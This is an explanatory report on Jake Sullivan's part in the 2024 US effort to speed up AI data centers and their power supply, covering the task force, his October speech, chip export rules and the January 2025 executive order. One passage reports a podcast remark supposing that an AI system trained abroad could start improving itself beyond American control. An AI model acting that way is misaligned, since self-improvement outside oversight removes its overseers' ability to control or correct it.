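# Jake Sullivan and the 2024 push for US AI data center and energy infrastructure

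## What did the White House start in September 2024, and what was Sullivan's part?

In September 2024, President Joe Biden's administration began an effort to speed up construction of AI data centers in the United States and the power plants and lines to supply them. An AI data center is a site full of computers that mainly develop or run AI models. The industry calls its processing capacity, which comes mostly from specialized chips, "compute". The effort began with a White House meeting of executives and officials on September 12 and the launch of a task force. It led to a January 2025 executive order that offered federal land to the builders, but President Donald Trump revoked the order that July. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, attended the meeting and argued in an October 2024 speech that the country should build this capacity at home for its security.

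Sullivan was national security adviser for Biden's whole term. The formal title is assistant to the president for national security affairs. A former White House aide told Statecraft that "assistant" is the highest of three White House ranks, above deputy and special assistant. The president chairs the National Security Council (NSC), and the adviser runs it day to day. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the NSC as the president's in-house body for security policy and, in the past, a hub for cross-department work on new technologies. An adviser can bring departments to agree and press them to move faster, but the departments control the permits, loans and land.

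### Why electricity had become a limit

A gigawatt is a billion watts of power at a given moment, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour measures energy over time, and one gigawatt running all year delivers 8.76 terawatt-hours. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers*, put five gigawatts at up to 100 times the needs of a standard large data center, so a standard one needs about 50 megawatts, or a twentieth of a gigawatt.

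Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, said at a think-tank event in December 2024 that the country had seen no spike in energy demand for about 25 years, according to the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Forecasters now expected one. Data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and the Energy Department expected 7% to 12% by 2028, according to the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), a review of power and permitting. The Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit, had forecast up to 9% by 2030, as Data Center Knowledge's *White House Launches AI Data Center Task Force with Industry Experts* (2024) reported. The top of Bloomberg Intelligence's range for 2030 was 17%, according to Axios' *Biden team looks to ease AI-climate collision* (2024). The forecasts varied partly because companies were secretive about the models they planned to train.

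A data center could be ready long before the power plant meant to supply it. A plant needs an interconnection, an approved physical link to the grid, before it can sell electricity, and large users need one too. Plants built between 2000 and 2007 typically waited less than two years between requesting a link and starting to operate. For those finished in 2023, the median wait was five years. According to the White House, nearly 2,600 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage were waiting for connections in late 2024, twice what the country already had. Hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centers on the largest scale, were asking utilities for connections of 300 to 1,000 megawatts or more within one to three years.

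Permits added to the delay, though the federal government controlled only some of them. It does not license data centers as such, but it gets involved when a project affects wetlands or air quality, or needs a power line that requires federal approval. In the *AI Assessment*, the White House estimated that new transmission lines take about four years on average, a full environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act about four, and a wetlands permit one and a half to two. Companies can pursue these in parallel, so the total wait can be shorter than the sum. State and local zoning can also take years, and a president can offer help with it but cannot issue the permit.

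### The roundtable of September 12

The White House listed 12 attendees from industry and 18 from government. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic represented AI developers, and Jensen Huang came from Nvidia, which designs the chips. Alphabet sent Ruth Porat, Microsoft sent Brad Smith, Amazon's cloud business sent Matt Garman and Meta sent Javier Olivan. The chief executives of two data center operators, CoreWeave and QTS, attended, as did those of two power companies, Andres Gluski of AES and Calvin Butler of Exelon. Arshad Mansoor came from the Electric Power Research Institute. The government attendees included Sullivan; chief of staff Jeff Zients and his deputy, Bruce Reed; National Economic Council director Lael Brainard; Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm; Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; and climate advisers John Podesta and Ali Zaidi. Nobody on the list came from a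 union, an environmental group or a consumer group.

The officials wanted the data centers to be in the United States and run on clean power, with jobs for American workers and no rise in household bills. They also wanted the companies to pay for some of the new supply. Gardner and Heavey's *Tech, US officials discuss AI development, power needs at White House* notes that Granholm had told Reuters in June that the administration was asking technology firms to invest in climate-friendly generation to cover their own growing demand.

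The companies mostly talked about the grid. Amazon said the group discussed modernizing it, getting permits faster and connecting carbon-free projects (Newsday, 2024). Huang told CNBC as he left that the growth rate would probably require "public-private collaboration" (*Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google execs meet with White House*, NBC Philadelphia).

OpenAI had a much larger request. After the roundtable, it gave the government a document on the benefits of five-gigawatt data centers in various states, Bloomberg reported in The Irish Times' *OpenAI pitched US on unprecedented data centre buildout* (2024). Its executives had been meeting officials for months, partly about the security concerns that foreign investment in its projects might raise. Five gigawatts would supply almost 3 million homes, and Microsoft's data centers worldwide had a total capacity of five gigawatts at the start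 of 2024. Data Center Dynamics later reported that one such site would hold two million chips, cover 30 million square feet and cost $100 billion. OpenAI presented its figures alongside a survey of China's new reactors and data centers, and called control of AI's future "the urgent question of our time".

In the document, OpenAI expected each site to employ about 4,000 permanent staff and 14,000 construction workers, but its state totals ranged from 31,671 new jobs in West Virginia to 48,279 in Texas. Most of the Texas total, at least, would have to come from work elsewhere in the economy. The company sought government policies to support more data center capacity. An OpenAI source called the five-gigawatt figure "illustrative".

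Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the nuclear operator Constellation Energy, had heard that Altman wanted five to seven of these sites. "I don't believe it's feasible as an engineer," he told Bloomberg, least of all on a schedule that would matter for national security. His doubt is more telling because Constellation, which had just agreed to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island for Microsoft, stood to profit from the demand.

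### What was new in the announcements

The White House came out of the meeting with seven items, only some of them new. The task force was new, as was an "AI datacenter engagement team" at the Energy Department, whose job was to steer developers toward federal loans, grants, tax credits and technical advice. The department had already drawn up its list of resources for data center developers in August, according to Gibson Dunn's *Biden Administration AI Data Center Push* (2024), a law firm's note to clients.

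The White House promised federal, state and local authorities more technical help with permits. The Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates reviews of large projects, would set timetables with data center developers and give agencies money to evaluate clean energy projects that served data centers more quickly. This expanded existing work, since the council already had authority to take on data centers.

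The Army Corps of Engineers, which rules on building in wetlands, would point developers to its nationwide permits. Each sets standard specifications for a type of project, and builders who meet them get through the wetlands process faster. The Corps promised to identify existing permits that fit data centers, but did not promise to write a new one for them. In January 2025 the White House still listed adapting an existing permit as a next step.

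The coal item restated existing work. The White House said the Energy Department would "continue to share resources" on reusing closed coal plants. The idea is reasonable because a retired plant has land and, more importantly, a grid connection that could spare a developer years of waiting. The White House later counted over a hundred sites that might qualify. The hyperscalers "reaffirmed" their existing pledges to reach net zero emissions and buy clean power, and in the last item the executives promised to keep talking.

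The White House's September 2024 actions did not change any environmental rule or require companies to do anything. Axios noted at the time that the energy measures were about cooperation rather than regulation.

### What the task force did

The National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy inside the White House, led the task force with the National Security Council and the office of the deputy chief of staff. The White House told the task force to find opportunities with AI companies, make sure agencies had enough staff and money, and have each agency name a single contact for developers. The task force also had to prioritize data centers according to their importance to security and the economy, and determine where existing law was enough and where Congress would have to act.

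Its best-documented act is a meeting on October 29, 2024, with power companies, grid operators, software firms and nonprofits. They discussed whether better software, including AI, could shorten the line of plants waiting for a grid connection. Willie Phillips, who chaired the federal energy regulator, explained how the agency's 2023 rule on connecting new plants would help. The Energy Department announced a coming program that would use AI to help developers submit applications that grid operators could assess more quickly. The wait for connections was a real bottleneck, but these efforts could not have produced much new power before Biden left office twelve weeks later.

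For the rest, the main source is the administration's own *AI Assessment*, which gives little detail. Much of its passage on the task force repeats the September instructions in the past tense. The White House reported that the task force gave several companies "tailored guidance on critical projects" and that the Corps sent recommendations to multiple hyperscalers, but it didn't name a company, a project or a permit. Buchanan said in December that companies had told the government that permitting was moving faster, but he chose to "skip some of the specifics". The claim may well be true, but readers can't check it from what the administration published.

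### The objections

Critics responded within a day. In Free Press' *Civil-Society Groups Slam White House Roundtable Between Tech and Utility Executives*, Emily Peterson-Cassin of the advocacy group Demand Progress Education Fund said the task force should include unions, climate experts and affected communities, and exclude companies under investigation over their AI business.

Thirty-five groups set out their objections in an October 4 letter that the National Consumer Law Center signed and posted (NCLC 2024). Their first objection was that the guest list left out climate, labor and consumer advocates. They argued that data center growth was already keeping coal plants open and expanding gas plants, and that ordinary customers would probably pay for it in their bills. States were also giving the same companies tax breaks, whose cost had risen in some places by three- or four-digit percentages.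 The administration was also taking advice from firms it was fighting in court. It had antitrust suits pending against Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and open inquiries into partnerships involving Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson replied that officials had held "dozens of meetings" with labor leaders, public interest groups, academics and industry, and that the task force would hear from a wide range of people, according to a newsletter item that the blog paxorex (2024) reposted. Her reply addressed the complaint about access, and some nonprofits did attend on October 29, but it did not address the complaint about who pays. The White House's stated aim was low costs for consumers, and in January it was still recommending further study of how to achieve this.

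### How much of this was Sullivan's work

The most direct evidence of Sullivan's part comes from Buchanan, who said that the chief of staff, the national security adviser (Sullivan) and the director of the National Economic Council "all convened" the September meeting. The NSC then co-led the task force.

NSC staff were in the room too. Tarun Chhabra, a deputy assistant to the president, coordinated technology and national security there, and Benjamin Della Rocca was a director in the same field. Buchanan had once held a post like Della Rocca's, but by 2024 worked out of the chief of staff's office. That makes three people from the NSC, counting Sullivan, against four from the National Economic Council. Chhabra stayed with the subject: in January he was explaining the new order to reporters, as both Insurance Journal (2025) and Fortune (2025) show. (He later became head of national security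 policy at Anthropic, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*.)

None of these accounts identifies who drafted the policy, but several details suggest that it was not Sullivan's office. Buchanan credited Zients with speeding up the agencies, though Zients was Buchanan's boss. Buchanan, in the chief of staff's office, was responsible for studying the obstacles to more AI capacity and power, and Brainard's council was responsible for coordinating the competitiveness review behind the *AI Assessment*. The White House did not name Sullivan among the officials at the October 29 meeting, though that session was about grid software, which was outside his usual area. The evidence supports describing Sullivan as a co-sponsor whose staff helped run the effort, but not as its architect.

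His critics seem to have changed their view of his role. The October letter went to Biden, Zients and Brainard, but not to Sullivan. In December, amid reports that the administration might fast-track data centers, he was among the addressees of two more letters. Public Citizen (2024) and dozens of other groups sent one on December 15, and five senators sent the other two days later (U.S. Senate, 2024). The groups had a particular reason to write to a national security adviser, because one of their conditions was that no data center running on natural gas should get a national security waiver.

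## Why did Sullivan treat computing power and electricity at home as national security matters?

Sullivan made his case most fully on October 24, 2024, six weeks after the roundtable, in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. Biden had just signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, a set of instructions to the departments that handle defense, intelligence and related work, and Sullivan was presenting it to future military and civilian leaders. He spent most of the speech urging the government to adopt AI faster. Only a few sentences dealt with electricity, and they depended on his earlier argument.

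### The argument in the October speech

Sullivan claimed that probably no technology would be more critical to national security in the years ahead than AI. His main evidence was speed. Up to 2018, scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, largely by hand. By 2022, Google DeepMind had used AI to predict hundreds of millions. Sullivan asked the audience to imagine the same pace in rocketry, stealth or nuclear physics.

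The experts he consulted disagreed about how long that pace would last. Some expected exponential progress within the decade, while others thought AI had reached a plateau or soon would. He said the government had to prepare for the whole range of outcomes. He didn't apply this point to power plants, but it is probably the best reason for building them early. Plants and transmission lines take years to build, so a government that waits to learn which experts were right may act too late. The risk of building early is that progress stalls and expensive plants have too few customers.

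Private companies were leading the development of AI, whereas the government had led on nuclear physics and space. Sullivan saw an advantage in this, since American firms had given the country its lead and taxpayers didn't have to pay the full cost of training models. But it also limited Washington, which could make it easier for companies to build in Ohio, for example, but could not order them to build there.

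The US lead in AI was not guaranteed. Rivals were investing heavily, stealing technology and trying to get AI into their armed forces first. Sullivan said the country needed skilled people, advanced chips, research money and electricity to stay ahead. He wanted companies to build "as much as possible here in the United States", in line with climate goals. He said the country would risk falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power" within a few years.

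Sullivan explained why AI companies need a great deal of electricity, but not why it has to be generated in the United States. If Microsoft trained a better model in Canada, the model would still belong to an American company.

Other officials gave reasons for building at home. In *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, Brainard (2024) warned the same day that critical technologies developed in the United States had previously moved offshore for lack of public support. In the January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), Biden set a goal of leading the world in AI data centers that run on clean power. He also gave two security reasons for building them at home: to keep powerful systems away from adversaries and to avoid dependence on other countries' infrastructure. Sullivan had warned about espionage in October but had not proposed domestic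 construction as the remedy. He took up the arguments about offshoring and dependence only after leaving office.

### What the memorandum ordered on power

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) made it policy to keep building the most advanced AI computing facilities in the United States. It directed the White House chief of staff's office to work with the Energy Department and other agencies to speed up permits, approvals and incentives for data centers and for the clean power plants, transmission lines and fiber-optic links around them. Officials had to work with state, local, tribal and territorial governments and stay within the country's climate goals.

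Biden set no gigawatt target or deadline for this work, although he gave agencies 90 or 180 days for several neighboring tasks. Sullivan's assignment in that part of the memorandum was to convene agencies on faster visas for people working with sensitive technologies. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* listed leading the permitting effort among the department's tasks, which overstates the role the memorandum gave it.

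The memorandum therefore gave presidential backing to work the task force had already begun, but it did not commit anyone to building the power supply Sullivan described.

### Were hundreds of gigawatts needed?

A plant's size in gigawatts is its maximum output, which no plant sustains all year. Its capacity factor is the share of that maximum it actually delivers. At full output all year, 100 gigawatts would produce 876 terawatt-hours. Solar panels with a capacity factor of 25% would produce about 219, and nuclear reactors at 90% about 788. Sullivan's phrase therefore covers both 20 gigawatts of solar, which would supply about 1% of US electricity use, and 200 gigawatts of nuclear, which would supply well over a third.

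The Electric Power Research Institute's high forecast for 2030, which officials had before the speech, works out to roughly 400 terawatt-hours a year for data centers. That December, the Energy Department estimated that their use would rise from 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 to between 325 and 580 in 2028. The International Energy Agency projected in April 2025 that US data centers would use about 240 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024. The table converts each increase into the plants that could supply it over a year.

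| Forecast | Extra electricity per year | If all nuclear | If all solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric Power Research Institute, high case, 2030 | about 220 TWh | 28 GW | 100 GW |
| Energy Department, low case, 2028 | 149 TWh | 19 GW | 68 GW |
| Energy Department, high case, 2028 | 404 TWh | 51 GW | 184 GW |
| International Energy Agency, 2030 | about 240 TWh | 30 GW | 110 GW |

"Tens" of gigawatts is accurate for almost any mix of plants. "Hundreds" requires a high forecast and heavy reliance on solar, which is more plausible than it sounds because nobody could build dozens of reactors in a few years. The yearly totals also leave out the batteries or backup plants that data centers would need at night, when solar produces nothing. But the forecasts cover all data centers, including those that store email and stream video.

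In December 2025, the research firm BloombergNEF forecast that US data centers would draw 106 gigawatts by 2035, 36% more than it had forecast that April. That figure is the power drawn, so covering it with solar would require several times as much generating capacity.

So the number was reasonable, though its range was conveniently wide. The claim about falling behind is harder to test, because demand forecasts estimate how much companies will build and use, not how much the country needs to stay ahead of China. Sullivan gave no estimate of China's compute and no threshold below which the American lead would disappear.

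Using clean power also needs its own justification, because a gas plant can run the same chips. In October, Sullivan's reason was climate policy. By early 2026 he also had a security reason, which he gave in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*. The batteries, motors and power electronics behind clean energy also go into drones and robots, and he did not want the United States to depend on China for them as it had once depended on the Middle East for oil. That is a good argument for making batteries in America, but a weaker one for running a particular data center on solar power, especially if the panels are imported.

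### Building at home while selling abroad

Sullivan also wanted other countries to use American AI. In the October speech he called the two aims "protect and promote", and he previewed a rule on advanced chip exports meant to serve both. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025. Makaryan (2025), in *Policy Highlights, Week of January 13, 2025*, summarized its three tiers: 18 close allies could buy chips without restriction, countries of concern faced severe limits, and all other countries got capped access.

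The rule also restricted where American companies could put their computers. A US cloud company seeking a general authorization to build in the middle tier had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. According to The New York Times' *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.'s Global Spread* (2025), officials wanted allied countries to be the preferred location for the largest data centers at a time when governments, particularly in the Middle East, were spending heavily to attract them.

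Sullivan gave the same priority to reporters on January 13, saying that the frontier of AI should stay in the United States "and our close allies", while other countries got the hardware to run AI applications (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2025). The government had spent about a year negotiating the policy internally.

The rule allowed a company to put up to half its compute in allied countries such as Japan or Norway. Allowing this largely accepts the objection that data centers there would serve American security about as well as data centers in Texas. The remaining reasons to build in the United States are that Washington can enforce its own laws there and no foreign government can shut off the power. But Sullivan's argument was about speed, and an ally with spare electricity might connect a large site years before an American utility could. He never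 publicly compared the benefits of building at home with the time that building in an allied country might save.

The rule had critics from the start. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, said it threatened American leadership in AI. *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security* (Stoddart, 2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had allowed 120 days for comments and a year for data centers to meet the security standards so that the next administration could adjust the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation.

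That same week, Trump was in the Gulf announcing AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, including a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Sullivan discussed the deals that summer on Nathan Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He did not oppose them outright. He wanted Gulf countries to use American chips rather than Chinese ones, and while in office he had encouraged partnerships between American and Emirati firms. But he wanted a limit on how many chips the United States sold, and strict security to keep them from reaching China.

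His reason for the limit supplied what was missing from the October speech. Sullivan argued that the United States had long depended on the Middle East for oil and should not now depend on it, "or anywhere else", for compute. He said the "lion's share" of American AI companies' new capacity and the most advanced training runs should be at home, which meant removing the bottleneck on power.

Relying on data centers abroad is partly like relying on foreign oil, because a host government can cut off a data center's electricity or seize the building. But a company with sites in several countries can move much of its work if it has spare capacity elsewhere. The danger comes from concentrating computing power in one country, which the rule's 7% cap addressed directly. That danger gives much less reason to avoid placing a moderate share in allied countries.

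### How the case changed after he left office

Sullivan did not regularly mention electricity in his public remarks on AI. At the January 13 briefing, the day before Biden signed the order on data centers, a reporter asked him to name the greatest geopolitical threat. He mentioned China and Russia, then chose the speed at which AI would change the world. He did not bring up electricity. Nor did he bring it up in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* during his last days in office, when he warned of lethal weapons in many hands, lost jobs and misinformation. He was more interested there in what relationship the government should have with private companies that held such powerful technology.

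Sullivan returned to the subject in January 2026 in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs essay he wrote with Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government. They asked whether AI would reach superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people and able to improve themselves; whether rivals could easily copy breakthroughs; and whether China was racing to build the most advanced models. Two answers to each question gave them eight possible futures, and they wanted officials to test every policy against all eight.

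Sullivan and Feldman counted computing power and the energy to run it among the few things the United States would need in most of the futures they considered. They warned that an electricity shortage could limit overall progress, and that some AI companies would rather train models overseas, where energy was cheaper and rules were looser.

But how much computing power and electricity the country needs depends heavily on how AI develops. If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is racing for it, even a small lead could be decisive, and a huge building program makes sense. If AI levels off and anyone can copy it, most of the advantage goes to whoever puts it to use first. The 2024 speech gave a single warning about falling behind, while the later essay makes the size of the program depend on a forecast. The essay's approach is more honest but less useful to anyone deciding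 how many gigawatts to build.

A common criticism is that the United States has worried too much about scale and too little about adoption. Sullivan partly agreed from the beginning. In the October speech, he said that the country could have the best team and still lose because it never put the team on the field. He went further in *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan, 2026), another Foreign Affairs essay, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that countries gain from inventions by spreading them through the economy. Sullivan wrote that the Soviet Union had failed to do this.

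Adoption also requires power, since people who use AI all day need data centers, but it weakens the case for the largest sites. Training a frontier model can take an enormous amount of electricity in one place, while everyday use can be spread over many smaller data centers, some abroad. Sullivan also wanted faster purchasing at the Pentagon, which requires no new power plants.

Sullivan was firmest about the importance of computing power. In the interview with The Wire China, he said that even in 2022, before ChatGPT, his team believed it was central to any advantage in AI. He thought the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, would name a lack of computing power as his biggest obstacle. For that reason, he objected when Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to China. A country that extends its lead by building at home can lose some of it through exports. But Sullivan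 conceded that it was too early to know how far an advantage in chips would become a lasting advantage in AI.

### Race, safety and talks with China

Some critics reject the idea of a race altogether. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article posted by the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that neither governments nor companies clearly know what winning would look like. By 2026 Sullivan had come to agree with much of this. In *The Tech High Ground* he called the idea of a race to a finish line misleading, because the contest had no end date and beating China was not enough if Americans ended up no safer or better off. He still recommended clean energy projects and faster permits, now as part of a decades-long industrial program.

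That is a change of emphasis from when Biden's senior officials privately told Axios that every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead in AI. If the contest has no finish line, connecting a data center a year or two late matters less than the October speech suggested, and there is more time to settle who pays for the power lines. Speed would be as urgent as before only if superintelligence is close and the first country to reach it can keep its lead, which Sullivan considers possible but not certain.

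A more serious worry is that competition makes AI more dangerous. Gardels argues in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* that the pursuit of national advantage can threaten human survival. Sullivan usually replies that safety helps a country move faster. He said in October that safety standards allowed early railroads to run trains at higher speeds, and that agencies will adopt AI sooner if they trust it. He wanted the government to test the most advanced systems before release.

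The railroad comparison addresses only part of the worry. Trust helps customers and soldiers adopt a finished product, but it doesn't stop a company from rushing tests because a competitor is about to release something better. More compute also lets all the competitors move faster.

Labenz also linked safety to location, suggesting that a five-gigawatt data center in Saudi Arabia might be where an AI system starts improving itself beyond American control. Sullivan strongly agreed that such training belonged in the United States. This may be the best safety argument for building at home, because a government can inspect or stop what happens on its own territory. But the argument holds only if the government has the rules and the will to do so, and Sullivan said in the same conversation that it was very hard to know which rules were right. He said he took the most extreme risks seriously but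 felt better equipped to deal with immediate ones such as cyberattacks.

His other answer is to negotiate with China while competing with it. Sullivan (2026), *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, argues that neither country can safely race ahead without talking to the other about the dangers. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan believes greater technological strength gives Washington more leverage in such talks.

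So far the talks have moved slowly. Sullivan told The Wire China that the nuclear statement was "the lowest of low hanging fruit" and had still taken a year to negotiate. An agreement to limit AI development would be far harder. In their essay, Sullivan and Feldman called such a deal plausible if both countries were racing toward superintelligence, but expected it to be fragile because neither side could easily check on the other and either could gain by breaking it.

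## What did the January 2025 order require of companies building on federal land?

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141. It offered companies federal land for frontier AI data centers, meaning those able to develop a model that roughly matches or beats the best of its time. The government would lease out the sites and speed up its own permits, and the companies would pay for construction. The companies would also have to run the data centers on clean power, protect their models from theft and let government experts test the models. The order imposed none of these duties on companies that built on private land.

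### From choosing sites to full operation

Biden allowed just under three years for the whole process, according to the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025).

| Date | What was due |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | The Defense and Energy Departments each name at least three possible sites |
| March 15, 2025 | The Interior Department names land for clean power plants and at least five geothermal zones |
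| March 31, 2025 | Defense and Energy invite bids, which close within 30 days |
| June 30, 2025 | Defense and Energy announce the winners and finish the leasing rules |
| End of 2025 | Agencies issue all the permits needed for construction |
| January 1, 2026 | Companies begin construction |
| December 31, 2027 | The data centers and their power supply run at full capacity |

The Defense and Energy Departments had to favor land with fairly clean air, near high-voltage lines and communities that wanted a data center. They also had to consult the national security adviser on whether a site would interfere with another security use. Sullivan's successor would handle this and the few other tasks the order gave the adviser. The Interior Department had to look for land where solar farms and other clean plants could serve the sites. Its geothermal zones were areas with enough underground heat to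 run power plants.

Bidders had thirty days, very little time for a project of this size, to explain how they would finance and build a site, what AI training they would do there and how they would keep it secure. Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) suggested that companies start gathering the information as soon as the Interior Department announced its land. It interpreted the order as aiming for six fully permitted data centers by the end of the year, and warned that such projects often take years to get their permits.

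The permits were the least realistic part of the schedule. Agencies would have six months after the winning bidders were chosen to finish permitting, though a full environmental impact statement took about four years on average. To save time, the Defense Department would study the typical environmental effects of AI data centers while the bids came in, and agencies would reuse that study when they reviewed each site. They could also apply "categorical exclusions", which exempt from longer review the types of work that normally do little harm. A fiber-optic cable might well qualify, but a gigawatt data center with its own power plants would be much harder to exempt.

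### Clean power in every hour

Each company had to obtain enough new clean power to cover its data center's use hour by hour, from plants whose electricity could reach the site. This is much stricter than the usual corporate promise. A firm that claims to run on 100% clean power generally totals its electricity use for the year and buys credits for the same amount of renewable energy, according to Heatmap's *Why Moving to 24/7 Clean Electricity Is Going to Be Really, Really*. Under that method, a New York company can run a data center on gas at night and offset it with credits from a California solar farm for power generated at midday.

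Suppose a data center draws one gigawatt all year, or 8.76 terawatt-hours. Four gigawatts of solar panels with a capacity factor of 25% produce the same amount:

4 gigawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.25 = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours

The data center is entirely clean by annual accounting, but the panels may produce three times what it can use on a sunny afternoon and nothing at midnight. Over a 14-hour winter night, it needs 14 gigawatt-hours from somewhere else. Even with batteries to cover the night, four gigawatts of solar would not be enough, because charging loses some energy and panels produce less in winter. The company would need more panels, some wind power or a plant that runs at all hours.

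Nuclear and geothermal plants can do that, though nobody could expect to build a new reactor by the end of 2027. Gas and coal plants also counted as clean if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide over the year and stored it permanently. The definition covered only the carbon dioxide a plant emits while running, so methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines did not count. The order excluded ordinary gas plants, even though many analysts expected AI to sharply increase demand for gas, as Axios' *Biden AI plan leaves unresolved questions about natural gas' role* (2025) noted.

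Biden wanted the rule to keep new data centers from taking clean power from other customers, causing shortages or raising emissions from the grid. Hourly matching deals with all three better than annual credits do. It also makes a site more expensive and probably slower to build, although Sullivan and others justified the policy by the need for speed. Chhabra, the NSC's technology coordinator, expected leading developers to want training sites of up to five gigawatts by around 2028 (Parvini, 2025, *Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly*). A site that size would need 20 gigawatts of solar just to match its electricity use over a year.

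### Costs, security and model testing

Companies had to pay for the data center, the power plants and any new transmission lines, as well as fair market value for the land, the government's environmental reviews and the eventual dismantling of the site. These requirements largely addressed the October 2024 letter's complaint about household bills. Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* objected that Biden offered few concrete ways of holding prices down. That criticism is too harsh for the federal sites, where the order specified what companies had to pay, but fair for data centers elsewhere, for which Biden ordered a study of electricity prices and offered advice to state regulators.

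Companies also had to follow government standards for physical security, cybersecurity and supply chains. The standards would cover model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to develop it. The Defense Department had to issue further rules within a year, with penalties, to protect the computers on its sites. According to KSL's *Biden signs executive order to ensure power for AI data centers*, Chhabra linked these precautions to the risk that AI could help people build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

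The operator of a frontier data center also had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office that studied and tested advanced models. Under the agreement, they would work together to evaluate models for national security and other serious risks. It would cover any model the company developed, ran or stored at the site, including models trained elsewhere.

The Biden administration used federal land and permits to get oversight that Congress had not required. That oversight was limited, since the order set no standard that a model had to pass and gave the institute no power to halt training or block a release. Companies could also avoid the condition by building on private land, so the condition would work only if building on federal sites was sufficiently faster.

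Other terms concerned national security. Companies had to disclose who was investing in the site and its models, and limit the involvement of anyone the departments objected to on security grounds. They had to help the government use AI for defense and intelligence, and offer it their models on terms no worse than market rates. They also had to buy an "appropriate share" of advanced chips made in the United States, or get approval for a plan to make such chips usable in their data centers. Officials would set that share for each project.

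The White House's summary of the lease duties, in *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, included high labor standards and prevailing wages. Parvini reported that companies would have to build with labor agreements. But the order itself only told the departments to consider bidders' labor plans, such as union agreements, when choosing winners. It did not list them among the required lease terms.

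### Could small companies take part?

Hurley (2025) reported an IT professional's concern that only major companies could take part. Just Security wrote that the long list of conditions could favor large companies, which can afford to comply, or deter investors altogether.

Biden's order required the departments to choose at least one bid from a group of small or medium-sized organizations if a qualified group applied. Companies on federal sites also had to plan how to offer startups and small firms any computing power not used for frontier training or otherwise committed. Will LaRivee of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that these measures could make the AI industry less dependent on its current leaders.

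That seems optimistic. At the reported price of OpenAI's proposed site, one gigawatt would cost about $20 billion. Few groups of small firms could raise that much, even with the technical help the departments were supposed to give them. And a large company that used all its chips for training would have nothing left to share.

### The grid, permits and nuclear power

For the federal sites, the Energy Department had to find places where the grid had unused connections and tell the winning companies about them. It could also introduce the companies to owners of unfinished clean power projects that had approval to connect to the grid, which could have saved years. The department also had to consider buying transformers, which are essential for grid connections, to give American manufacturers steady enough demand to expand.

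Biden gave one part of the order a title promising nationwide improvements to permitting and power supply, but some of its measures still applied only to federal sites. The new categorical exclusions, for example, were to support AI projects there. The measures that did reach private land were more modest:

- Federal permitting agencies had to assign staff to AI projects.
- The Army Corps of Engineers had to list the existing nationwide permits that could help data centers, then create new ones where appropriate, a step it had not promised in September 2024.
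- The Energy Department had to ask utilities how they connect large users and publish a report within a year.

The order gave the Defense and Energy Departments 180 days to list up to ten sites where new nuclear reactors could serve AI data centers by the end of 2035. The departments then had to publish plans for getting reactors built there. These reactors might help data centers in the 2030s, but they would come too late for any that had to open in 2027.

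Gibson Dunn pointed out that the order did not provide for coordination with the owners of local distribution grids, which states generally regulate, or speed up the many non-federal permits that new power lines would need. Projects on federal land could therefore still have to wait for state or county approval.

The order gave the Energy Department 60 days to publish draft reporting requirements that included water use. The draft was only for public comment, and the order's targets for using water efficiently were voluntary. J. Alan Roberson, who heads an association of state drinking water officials, overstated the gap when he told Parvini that Biden could have told agencies to collect information on how much water data centers use, but had not.

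### How much of this was binding?

In January 2025 the order bound no companies, because none had a lease. It bound federal agencies, but loosely. The departments had to name sites "if possible", and had to offer only those they had legal authority to lease. They had to impose the lease terms only to the extent that doing so was within their powers and consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest. An energy secretary who thought hourly matching was slowing down AI could probably have dropped it on those grounds.

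Even the dates for starting construction and reaching full operation were targets. Biden provided no new money, so agencies depended on what Congress had already given them. Nobody could sue to enforce the order.

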